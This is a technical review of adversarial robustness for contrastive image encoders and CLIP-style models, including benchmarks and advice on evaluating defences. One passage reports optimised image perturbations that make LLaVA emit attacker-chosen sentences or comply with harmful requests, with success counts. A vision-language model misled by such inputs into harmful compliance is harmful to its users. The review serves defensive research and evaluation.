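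| 0.05 | 95.5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

With augmentation at full strength, ACL scored 37.62% under AutoAttack. The best fixed strength, about 0.5, raised this to 41.79%, still well below the 46.23% of supervised adversarial training. Weaker augmentation reduced the overlap and the gap between training and test images, but the encoder learned poorer representations.

Their method, DynACL, therefore starts with strong augmentation and weakens it in steps:

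s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ × K/T

Here t is the number of completed passes through the data, T is the planned total, K is the number of passes in each step, and the brackets mean rounding down. With K = 50 and T = 1,000, the strength starts at 1, falls by 0.05 every 50 passes, and is 0.05 for the last 50. The encoder first learns to group images under heavy distortion and then becomes robust on images that look more like the test set.

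The weights of ACL's two losses change at the same time. The clean loss has weight 1 − w and the adversarial loss 1 + w, where w = ⅔(1 − s). Both weights start at 1, and in the last 50 passes the clean loss has weight 0.37 and the adversarial loss 1.63.

DynACL++ adds a short second stage to DynACL. It clusters the training images using the encoder with its clean normalisation, and treats the clusters as classes. It trains a linear layer to predict these classes, then fine-tunes the whole network with TRADES for about 25 passes. This stage narrows the gap between telling images apart and telling classes apart, without using any true labels.

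The next table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. For the first two columns of figures, Luo and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear layer on clean, labelled images. For the last column, they fine-tuned the whole network on labelled, attacked images.

| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35 | 46.23 | 48.96 |
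| RoCL | 77.90 | 26.12 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 79.32 | 37.62 | 49.46 |
| AdvCL without ImageNet | 73.23 | 37.46 | 48.58 |
| AdvCL with ImageNet | 80.85 | 42.57 | 49.97 |
| DynACL | 77.41 | 45.04 | 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 | 46.46 | 50.31 |

The schedule alone improved ACL by 7.4 points, and the second stage alone improved it by 5.6. Together they improved it by 8.8, so their benefits partly overlap.

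Luo and colleagues write that DynACL++ is the first method of its kind to beat its supervised counterpart. On CIFAR-10 it would be fairer to say that it had comparable robustness and somewhat lower ordinary accuracy, since it led by 0.23 points under attack and trailed by 4.5 points on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100 the supervised network was more accurate both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, where it scored 23.27% against 20.05% for DynACL++.

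Full fine-tuning with labels nearly removed the differences between the methods. RoCL went from 20 points behind the supervised network to four points behind, and DynACL ended 1.6 points ahead of it. A developer who has labels for every image and the compute for adversarial fine-tuning therefore gains little from choosing the best pre-training method.

### Where the method stands against supervised training

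Later work has moved away from attacking the contrastive loss directly. DeACL first trains an ordinary SimCLR network as a teacher, then trains a student network to match the teacher's representations of clean images and to keep its own representations stable under attack. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) adds a projection head to the student so that it doesn't have to copy every feature of a non-robust teacher. The student's loss uses cosine similarity between positive pairs and has no negatives, so only the teacher learns contrastively.

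The results for a small network (ResNet-18) and a larger one (WideResNet-34-10) on CIFAR-10 are as follows, in percent, again with a frozen encoder.

| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, unaltered | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, supervised | 83.74 | 47.60 | 85.50 | 51.59 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 | 46.46 | 80.97 | 45.50 |
| DeACL | 80.05 | 48.15 | 83.83 | 48.85 |
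| ProFeAT | 81.68 | 47.02 | 87.62 | 51.95 |

DynACL++ gained nothing from the larger network, while TRADES gained four points. On the larger network, ProFeAT led TRADES by only 0.36 points under attack, about twice the standard deviation of ProFeAT's three runs (0.19), but by two points on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, the larger ProFeAT network led TRADES by about one point on both measures. These results are fairly strong for training without labels, but they are better evidence for distillation from a contrastive teacher than for adversarial views in the contrastive loss.

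Training time has been another concern, because every training step includes several PGD steps. Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, reduce it by computing one gradient for both the perturbation and the network's weights, and repeating each batch a few times. They also use 16 crops of each image instead of two, with a loss that pulls every crop towards the average of all of them and has no negatives. Their method trained in 97 minutes and reached 27.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 934 minutes and 12.6% for an adversarially trained SimCLR.

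The extra crops were not the main reason for that gain. SimCLR with the attacks that need less compute reached 27.5% in 157 minutes, although it was about six points less accurate on unaltered images than the version with 16 crops. Ghofrani and Jamshidi also report beating supervised training, but that comparison is less convincing than the savings in time. Their supervised networks scored only 16% and 24% under PGD, about half of what other studies achieve. Their AutoAttack results also contain an impossible pattern, with one network scoring 23.9% at 4/255 and 26.6% at the larger budget of 8/255.

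Researchers still publish new versions of adversarial contrastive training, such as *C-LEAD* (2025). Ordinary networks trained without adversarial views remain vulnerable to attack. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a standard ResNet-50 with self-supervised predictive pre-training and no adversarial training had 0.31% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 8/255.

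The best supervised models are now well ahead. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from a public ranking of CIFAR-10 defences, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at the same budget. DynACL++ would stand near the bottom of that range and ProFeAT in its lower half. The comparison is uneven because the leading models are much larger and train on millions of generated images. Still, a method that only matches TRADES on the same network falls short of the best available defence. Supervised robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify only 82% to 94% of these images correctly, and even models of the same design trained without attacks do substantially better.

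The advantage of adversarial contrastive training is clearest when labels are scarce. On STL-10, a dataset with far more unlabelled than labelled images, DynACL++ scored 47.21% under AutoAttack, while the supervised network scored 29.21%. Jiang and colleagues kept only 1% of CIFAR-10's labels and used each network to predict the rest before adversarial training. With ACL pre-training, 86.7% of the predicted labels were correct, and the final classifier scored 50.7% under PGD. Without pre-training, 37.7% were correct, and the final classifier scored 30.5%.

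## Image-text models such as CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) applies the contrastive loss to pictures and their captions. Developers use such models to filter datasets and detect not-safe-for-work images (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness in Both Domains*). As with the meme classifiers, an attacker can alter either the picture or the text, so a defence that covers only one may leave the other open to attack.

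### How CLIP classifies

CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which produce vectors of the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. Its developers trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet. The loss is a form of InfoNCE in which a picture's own caption is the positive and the other captions in the batch are the negatives.

A developer can then classify pictures without training on labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot classification. They write a description tₖ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP computes

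p(k | x) = exp(cos(f(x), g(tₖ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), g(tⱼ))/τ)

where τ is the temperature. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to the description of a cat and 0.24 to that of a dog. At a temperature of 0.01, CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%. An attacker only has to shift the difference between the two similarities by a little over 0.03 to change the answer.

### Why matching captions is not enough

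CLIP's loss compares pictures with captions, not with altered copies of themselves. Similar captions pull together the vectors of cat photographs that look quite different, so the encoder learns to ignore much of the variation between ordinary pictures. But no term in the loss limits how far an optimised perturbation can move a picture's vector. To find such a perturbation, an attacker can treat the class descriptions as a fixed classification layer and run PGD through the image encoder.

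*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did this with two of the attacks from AutoAttack. Across 13 datasets, a large CLIP model classified 73.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 0.0% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for small images. The text encoder is less fragile, but accuracy on AG News fell from 74.4% to 44.7% when Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed one well-chosen character in each item.

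### CLAP's augmented prompts

In *CLAP*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to improve CLIP by randomly augmenting only the text. They trained without attacked inputs, so every attack in their tests was unseen.

Combining each class name with ten colours, three sizes, eight image types and two art styles gives 480 prompts per class, such as "a realistic painting of a large red car". Augmentation deletes a prompt's size, colour, image type or art style, or changes its word order. Deleting the size from the example gives "a realistic painting of a red car".

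The method freezes CLIP's text encoder and trains a small two-layer network on top of it. One term of the contrastive loss treats a prompt and its augmented copy as a positive pair, and a second term does the same for the augmented copy and the bare class name. After training, the developer applies the small network to the outputs of both encoders, so it also changes image vectors even though it was trained only on text. Training took between 11 and 47 minutes on one graphics card.

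For comparison, Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of network on image features. They generated one picture from each prompt and used random crops and colour distortion as augmentations. This version is called Im.Aug.

### The claim about content and style

Cai and colleagues describe a picture as the result of hidden content variables, which determine the class, and hidden style variables, which cover everything else, such as colour or medium. Contrastive training on augmentations that change only the style should therefore make the network keep the content and discard the style. An earlier theorem supports this if the augmentation changes every style variable.

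They argue that text makes this condition easier to meet, because replacing the word "photo" with "sketch" is much simpler than turning a photograph of a dog into a sketch.

The argument assumes that pictures and sentences come from the same content and style variables, and that the process generating each is reversible, so the variables could be recovered from either. Short prompts can hardly satisfy this, because "a large red car" gives no information about the background, lighting or camera angle. The theorem requires the augmentations to change those properties, which they do not. The argument also assumes that CLIP's two encoders represent content and style in much the same way. Otherwise, a network trained on text vectors would discard the wrong parts of image vectors.

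False negatives also hinder the separation, because the network can push "a small blue car" away from "a large red car" only by keeping some information about size or colour.

Even if a method separated named styles perfectly, it would not defend against an optimised perturbation, because no word in the prompts describes a faint pattern of pixel changes and the image encoder that the pattern exploits is unchanged.

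### CLAP under attack

Cai and colleagues tested CLAP on four collections of pictures in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They attacked it with FGSM, 20 steps of PGD and 20 steps of C&W, all with a budget of about 8/255, and compared it only with undefended CLIP and Im.Aug. The table shows how many percentage points CLAP gained over undefended CLIP when the description was the class name alone.

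| Dataset | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +1.5 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| VLCS | +6.2 | +6.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| OfficeHome | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| DomainNet | +0.9 | +21.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The average gain under FGSM is 7.6 points, but most of it comes from DomainNet. On the other three datasets, CLAP gained about as much under FGSM as it did on unaltered pictures, so it was slightly more accurate but not noticeably more robust. The DomainNet result may be a mistake. The table lists undefended CLIP's accuracy there as 22.5%, the same as for a different classifier, although the two classifiers' accuracies differ by about 14 to 20 points for Im.Aug and CLAP.

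Under the stronger attacks, PGD and C&W, CLAP's average accuracy was 14.0% and 12.1%, gains of only 1.0 and 1.1 points over undefended CLIP. These scores are probably too high, since undefended CLIP kept 13.0% under PGD, while the even stronger attacks in *Robust CLIP* reduced a larger CLIP model's accuracy to zero at a quarter of the budget.

CLAP did better with a linear classifier trained on one labelled picture per class. Under PGD, average accuracy rose from 16.9% to 28.6%. Most of the increase came from PACS, where accuracy rose from 34.8% to 73.4%. Without PACS, the average gain was 2.7 points. C&W reduced the same PACS classifier to 27.0% at the same budget, so PGD had missed many errors. CLAP also gained about 10 points on unaltered PACS pictures in this setting.

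CLAP outperformed Im.Aug on average under all three attacks, which supports augmenting text instead of images for this purpose. It also made CLIP less sensitive to wording. Across three ways of phrasing the description, average accuracy on unaltered pictures varied by 2.7 points with CLIP and 1.1 points with CLAP. But CLAP's gain over an undefended model under attack was modest, and the paper does not compare it with a method that trains on attacks.

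### Training on attacked pictures

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, adapts ordinary adversarial training to CLIP. It attacks each picture with PGD and trains the image encoder to match the attacked picture to the correct class description, while the text encoder stays fixed. Although the method is called contrastive, its loss is cross-entropy over the class descriptions. Each class has only one description, so there are no false negatives.

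TeCoA usually trains on ImageNet, and Schlarmann and colleagues identify a weakness in this. The loss considers only the descriptions of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the picture vectors in ways that damage comparisons with other descriptions. Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy f₀ of the original image encoder and trains the new encoder f to minimise

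max over z of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

where z is any picture within the attack budget of x. The attacked picture should keep the vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. This loss has only the alignment half of contrastive training. It needs no negatives to prevent collapse, because the original vectors already differ from one another.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that a picture's similarity to any text changes little if the picture's vector stays close to the original. But the guarantee is too loose to replace measuring robustness. If the vector moves by a tenth of its length, the bound allows the similarity to change by 0.2, far more than the 0.03 that separates cat from dog in the example above.

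The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 13 datasets not used for training. The first column gives the budget used in training.

| Model | Unaltered | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Much of the protection therefore carried over to new classes and kinds of picture. Some of it also held against attacks twice as large as those used in training, although FARE lost more than TeCoA there. FARE's main advantage is on unaltered pictures, where it scored about seven points higher. On ImageNet, TeCoA did better both with and without attacks, as expected, because it trains on ImageNet's labels.

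Schlarmann and colleagues also put these encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and tried to make it produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. At 2/255, their 10,000-step attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP encoder and in none with TeCoA or FARE. At 4/255, it succeeded five times against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255, three times against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and never against the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255.

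In another test, they optimised pictures to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, it complied with 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder, 14 with TeCoA and 15 with FARE. Without an attack, the numbers were 12, 14 and 13. At 64/255, the attack also worked against the robust encoders, and LLaVA complied with 23 requests with either of them and 36 with the original. The attack had a new aim, but it changed pixels as the attacks used in training did. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that a better attack might do more damage.

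### Training both encoders

TeCoA and FARE leave the text encoder unchanged. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMCoA, which trains both encoders with two losses. One matches attacked images to clean text, and the other matches clean images to attacked text.

The attacks are PGD at 1/255 on images and BERT-Attack on text, limited to one token in a description such as "This is a photo of a cat". The replaced token is usually the class name. The text attack is somewhat artificial for a classifier, because the developer writes the descriptions and an attacker would need access to them. It is more realistic for a search engine, where users supply the text. Replacing "cat" may also change the description's meaning, leaving the model no correct answer to preserve.

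Zhou and colleagues trained with each loss alone and with both together. The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet, which they also used for training. The joint attack alters both the image and the descriptions.

| Training | Unaltered | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 59.2 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| Clean pictures and text | 64.6 | 3.9 | 17.6 | 3.5 |
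| Attacked pictures only | 53.5 | 32.6 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| Attacked text only | 51.5 | 3.1 | 50.8 | 8.0 |
| Both (MMCoA) | 67.8 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

Robustness did not transfer between images and text. Training on attacked images did not change accuracy under the text attack, and training on attacked text raised accuracy under the image attack by less than clean fine-tuning did.

On CIFAR-10, training on one kind of attack seems to help against the other, but exposure to the dataset can explain both gains. Training on attacked text raised accuracy under the image attack from 9.3% to 28.9%, and training on attacked images raised accuracy under the text attack from 79.7% to 86.8%. Fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 data gave higher accuracy than either, 63.9% under the image attack and 96.2% under the text attack.

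Combining the losses helped against the image attack on ImageNet, where MMCoA reached 46.6%, compared with 32.6% for the image loss alone and 41.5% for a separately tuned TeCoA. But TeCoA did slightly better against image attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so training on attacked text doesn't reliably improve the defence against image attacks.

The joint attack is not the worst case, because it left the original CLIP with 1.8% accuracy, more than the 0.8% under the image attack alone. Zhou and colleagues also tested Co-Attack, which they had left out of training. It alters the text first, then perturbs the picture to move its vector away from those of both the altered text and the original picture. Under this attack on CIFAR-100, MMCoA scored 60.4%, TeCoA 48.1% and the original CLIP 9.2%. Co-Attack takes its text changes from BERT-Attack, so it had much in common with the attacks used to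 train MMCoA.

Protection for text was also much weaker on new datasets. After training on ImageNet, MMCoA averaged 22.0% under the joint attack across 15 datasets, against 20.0% for TeCoA and 4.6% for CLIP. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method significantly improved on the original CLIP under the text attack alone. The class names in those datasets were largely new, and training against replacements for ImageNet's class names apparently did little to protect others.

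### A clearer test of transfer between images and text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give the clearest evidence on transfer. Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to the text encoder. It searches for a damaging typo and trains the encoder to give the misspelt sentence the original vector of the correctly spelt one. The search tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there. During training, it rejects typos that create new English words.

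They tested all four combinations of an ordinary or robust image encoder with an ordinary or robust text encoder. In the results below, the image attack had a budget of 2/255, and the text attack, Charmer, could change one character. Accuracy is in percent.

| Robust encoders | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | AG News, unaltered | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
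| Image only | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text only | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

A robust image encoder did not protect against typos, nor did a robust text encoder protect against altered pictures. Two larger models showed the same pattern. Although the encoders share a vector space, they have separate weights, so training one to ignore a perturbation does not change how the other encodes its own input.

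The experiment also compares random and optimised typos within one training method. Random typos raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half the 18.7-point gain from optimised ones. Jones and colleagues had found much less protection from random typos, but their attacker could change every word.

LEAF trained on single-character changes but still did best when Charmer could make up to five. In a search test, changing two characters lowered the share of queries with the right picture ranked first from 49.1% to 30.7% for ordinary CLIP, and from 48.7% to 40.2% for CLIP with two robust encoders. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks optimised on the picture and text together.

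### Results from 2026

Most recent work still concentrates on images. *TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires an attacked image to match its own class better, by a margin, than similar classes. It also moves the vectors of the class descriptions further apart while trying to preserve their original relations. The model was trained on attacks at 1/255 and tested against PGD at up to 8/255, so the larger budgets were unseen in training.

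Across 14 datasets, TIMA scored 32.7% at 1/255 and 21.7% at 8/255, compared with 28.0% and 8.4% for TeCoA. However, the attack was not thorough enough to show that TIMA's robustness extends to a budget eight times larger. On Food101, a set of food photographs, undefended CLIP scored higher at 8/255 (10.1%) than at 1/255 (4.0%), whereas a thorough attack would have been at least as effective with the larger budget.

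Ma and colleagues also trained TIMA on clean pictures alone, and it kept 11.7% accuracy at 1/255. They compare this with 0.9% for TeCoA trained on clean pictures. But undefended CLIP kept 8.4% in their main test, so the gain over the original model is only about three points.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) provides a stronger comparison, using two attacks from AutoAttack. Its method, TRAG, adds to TeCoA's loss a penalty for moving picture vectors away from their original positions. Unlike FARE, which penalises movement equally in every direction, TRAG penalises it most in the directions in which a description's vector moves when its wording changes slightly, since those directions are likely to matter for meaning.

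The table shows average accuracy in percent over 16 datasets. Each model trained on ImageNet with the same budget as the attack.

| Method | Large model, unaltered | Large model, 2/255 | Small model, unaltered | Small model, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.1 | 40.0 | 37.5 | 14.0 |
| FARE | 69.1 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 17.9 |
| TRAG | 70.8 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 22.2 |

TRAG does better than both older methods with and without attacks, but even the large model gets about half the images wrong under attacks with a budget of 2/255. The datasets were mostly new to the models, but the attacks used the same norm and budget as in training.

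Cui and colleagues also attacked the text in a search test, although all the methods they compared had trained only the image encoder. When the models had to find captions for a picture, BERT-Attack lowered TRAG's average recall from 89.2% to 54.2% and TeCoA's from 81.1% to 41.9%. The eight methods ranked in the same order with and without the attack, except that second and third place were reversed, so TRAG's lead under text attacks may reflect better matching of pictures and captions in general. The comparison leaves out undefended CLIP, so it gives no evidence that training on attacked pictures protected the models against text attacks.

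Other researchers try to avoid adversarial training of the model they want to protect. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that an ordinary CLIP model can provide some robustness for a CLIP model of a different design, and uses this to strengthen the second model. Other defences are applied while the model is in use and do not change its weights. Some exploit the fact that clean and attacked pictures react differently to added random noise. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), these defences can also distort the vectors of clean pictures, so they, too, often trade ordinary accuracy for robustness.

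## How to test a defence against attacks it has not seen

A weak test can make almost any defence look good, and stronger tests often lower the reported accuracy. RoCL kept only 26.12% accuracy when other researchers retrained it and ran AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the attack limits set in each defence's own paper.

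### What a fair test needs

The tester should finalise the test attacks before anyone tunes the defence. A developer who adjusts the temperature or the strength of the blur while watching the results on the test attacks is in effect training on them. The developer can tune on a separate set of attacks instead.

The attacks should also differ in substance from the training alterations, but most of the nine attacks in the meme experiment did not. For images, the tester can measure this difference with the minimal sample distance. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing defences that are meant to be general with rotations, shifts, common corruptions and increasingly strong random noise, provided the developer has not trained on them. That condition rules out some of these for SimCLR, because its training crops already move objects around the frame.

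The attacker should know the defence and design the attack around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops such attacks for thirteen published defences. For each defence, the researchers looked for reasons it might fail, wrote a loss function that gradient descent could use to find inputs that defeat it, and revised the function after each attempt. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* tests contrastive defences with one attack on the whole classifier and another on the encoder alone.

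Developers don't always mean the same thing by "adaptive attack". *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code broke a published defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers replied that they had taken the term to mean the best existing attack for each input. They had left for future work any attacks designed specifically against Sabre.

Tests should report accuracy on unaltered inputs alongside robust accuracy. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs from 95% to 85% and raises robust accuracy from 5% to 45%. If all errors are equally bad, the defence helps only when more than one input in five is an attack.

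Averaging accuracy over several attacks can overstate robust accuracy. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 40 of 100 images, with no overlap, the average accuracy is 60%, but an attacker who tries both leaves only 20% of the images correctly classified.

To attribute an improvement to the contrastive loss, the tester also needs the control run with the same alterations and λ set to zero, and several training runs of each version. Kang and colleagues repeated their attacks with five random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.1 points or less in the scores of two networks, but repeating only the attack does not measure how much the scores would change if the networks were retrained.

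### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient-based attack has failed to find errors that exist:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time;
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses;
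- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

An attacker with more steps, more knowledge or a larger perturbation budget can do everything a more restricted attacker can. If the restricted attacker succeeds more often, the other attacker's search must have gone wrong. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the picture with one from another class.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds any large gap between one-step and multi-step attacks to the list, because such a gap suggests that the gradient at the original image points in an unhelpful direction.

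Sabre's developers objected that the comparison between one-step and iterative attacks is valid only if the iterative attack does not change already misclassified images, presumably because further changes can accidentally correct some of them. A tester can remove this objection by counting every image that was misclassified before the attack as an error.

A defence can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of attack steps. If more attacks then succeed, the original search stopped too early. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attacks. It runs each attack on a range of models and measures how close it comes to the best result that any combination of known attacks has achieved.

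### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues created ImageNet-UA to test image classifiers on new types of distortion. They published a first version in 2019 and revised it in 2020 and 2023. In the 2020 version, Kang and colleagues reserve six optimised attacks for testing:

- ℓ1 changes pixels within an ℓ1 budget;
- Elastic warps the image;
- JPEG alters the frequencies that the JPEG format stores, instead of the pixels;
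- Fog and Snow add simulated weather;
- Gabor covers the image with a striped noise pattern.

These attacks have no common unit of size, so the benchmark compares each result with what adversarial training can achieve. For an attack A at size ε, ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that a standard network reaches after adversarial training on A itself. The score of a model M is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

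where k runs over six sizes and Acc is the model's accuracy under attack. If a model's six accuracies add up to 240 and the six ATA values to 400, its score is 60. The sizes range from one that barely affects an adversarially trained network to one that brings its accuracy below 25% or confuses people. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. The ℓ∞ score uses the same formula, but the ℓ∞ attack does not count towards mUAR.

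| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | ℓ∞ score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 attacks, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255, and ℓ2 attacks, 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training on attacks in one norm also protected against other distortions, but the protection was limited. When the ℓ∞ training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points but mUAR fell by nearly five. A developer who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the network that was worse on average against the others. Training on ℓ2 attacks worked better, and adding ℓ∞ attacks doubled the computation for a gain of 0.1 points. Even the best networks had only about half the accuracy that training on each test attack would have given.

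Specialisation also appears with other attacks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) includes CIFAR-10 networks trained on an attack that warps the image. Doubling the training budget raised accuracy under that attack from 53.9% to 76.1%, but average accuracy under unseen attacks rose only from 1.4% to 3.7%.

AugMix, a random augmentation method, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images. The model's score improved on five of the six attacks but stayed at 1.8 on the sixth, JPEG.

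### The 2023 revision

In the current version, eight of the 19 attacks form the main test and the other eleven are available for tuning. The eight are JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood (a pattern of rings), Glitch (shifted colour bands), Kaleidoscope (coloured shapes) and Pixel (coarse blocks). The attacker runs PGD on the settings of the distortion, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The new score, UA2, is the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength, and is not divided by ATA.

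Kang and colleagues checked that the attacked images still showed their original subjects. People identified 91.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.4% of unaltered images. Accuracy was lowest for the Glitch attack, at 80.2%.

They also scored ResNet-50 networks on random versions of the same distortions:

| Training | Random distortions | Optimised distortions (UA2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
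| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ℓ2 attacks, 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Augmentation did best against random distortions, and adversarial training did best against optimised distortions of the same types. A tester who used only random snow and warping would have ranked the defences in the wrong order for an attacker who optimises the distortions. Trying many random settings doesn't solve the problem. In another test, a random search with 1,000 attempts per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%.

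Adversarial training and augmentation can work together. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 4/255 gave 37.3% accuracy on unforeseen attacks (UA2). Adding PixMix, another augmentation method, raised UA2 to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached a UA2 of 15.0%, though on a smaller network. These experiments did not use a contrastive loss.

### Unforeseen attacks as a generalisation problem

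ImageNet-UA measures how far protection extends but provides no theory of when it should. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) treats this as a generalisation problem. The developer trains on a source set S(x) of altered versions of each input x, and the attacker chooses from a larger target set T(x) that contains S(x). "Unforeseen" here means that the attacker has all the options used in training, plus others the developer didn't assume.

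Let L_S(f) be the average loss of classifier f when the attacker picks the worst input in S, and L_T(f) the same for T. The developer can measure only L̂_S(f), the loss on the training examples. The gap between that figure and the loss the attacker can cause has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

The bracket on the right is the usual difference between training data and new data. The one on the left comes from the change of attack, and Dai and colleagues bound it using the variation of the encoder h:

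V(h, T) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

This is the greatest distance the attacker can create between the representations of two altered versions of the same input. The bound is

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where σ limits how much the classification layer can stretch distances and ρ limits how fast the loss can change. The worst input in S and the worst input in T both belong to T, so their representations can't be further apart than the variation allows. The layer and the loss can enlarge that difference only by the factors σ and ρ.

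The developer doesn't know T and can't measure V(h, T), so Dai and colleagues look for an expansion function s. This is an increasing function with s(0) = 0 and V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every encoder h the developer might train. If one exists, reducing the variation on S also lowers the upper limit on the variation on T. For example, if T allows twice the ℓ∞ budget of S and the encoder outputs one weighted sum of the pixels, the variation doubles, so s(v) = 2v. If S contains only the unaltered input, the variation on S is zero for every encoder and no such function exists.

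Their method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to adversarial training:

loss on the worst input in S + λ × max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

The program uses PGD to find x′ and x″ jointly. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the ℓ∞ 12/255 and warping columns, the attacker may use either the training attack or the one named in the column heading. In the last column, the attacker may choose among ℓ∞ attacks up to 12/255, ℓ2 attacks up to 1, warping and recolouring.

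| Training attack | λ | Unaltered | Training attack | ℓ∞ 12/255 | Warping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 1 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 13.43 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 18.62 | 12.59 |

The penalty greatly improved protection against warping, which no network had trained on, and slightly improved accuracy under the training attack. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3 to 10 points. Accuracy against an attacker who could choose any of the attacks still reached only about 12%.

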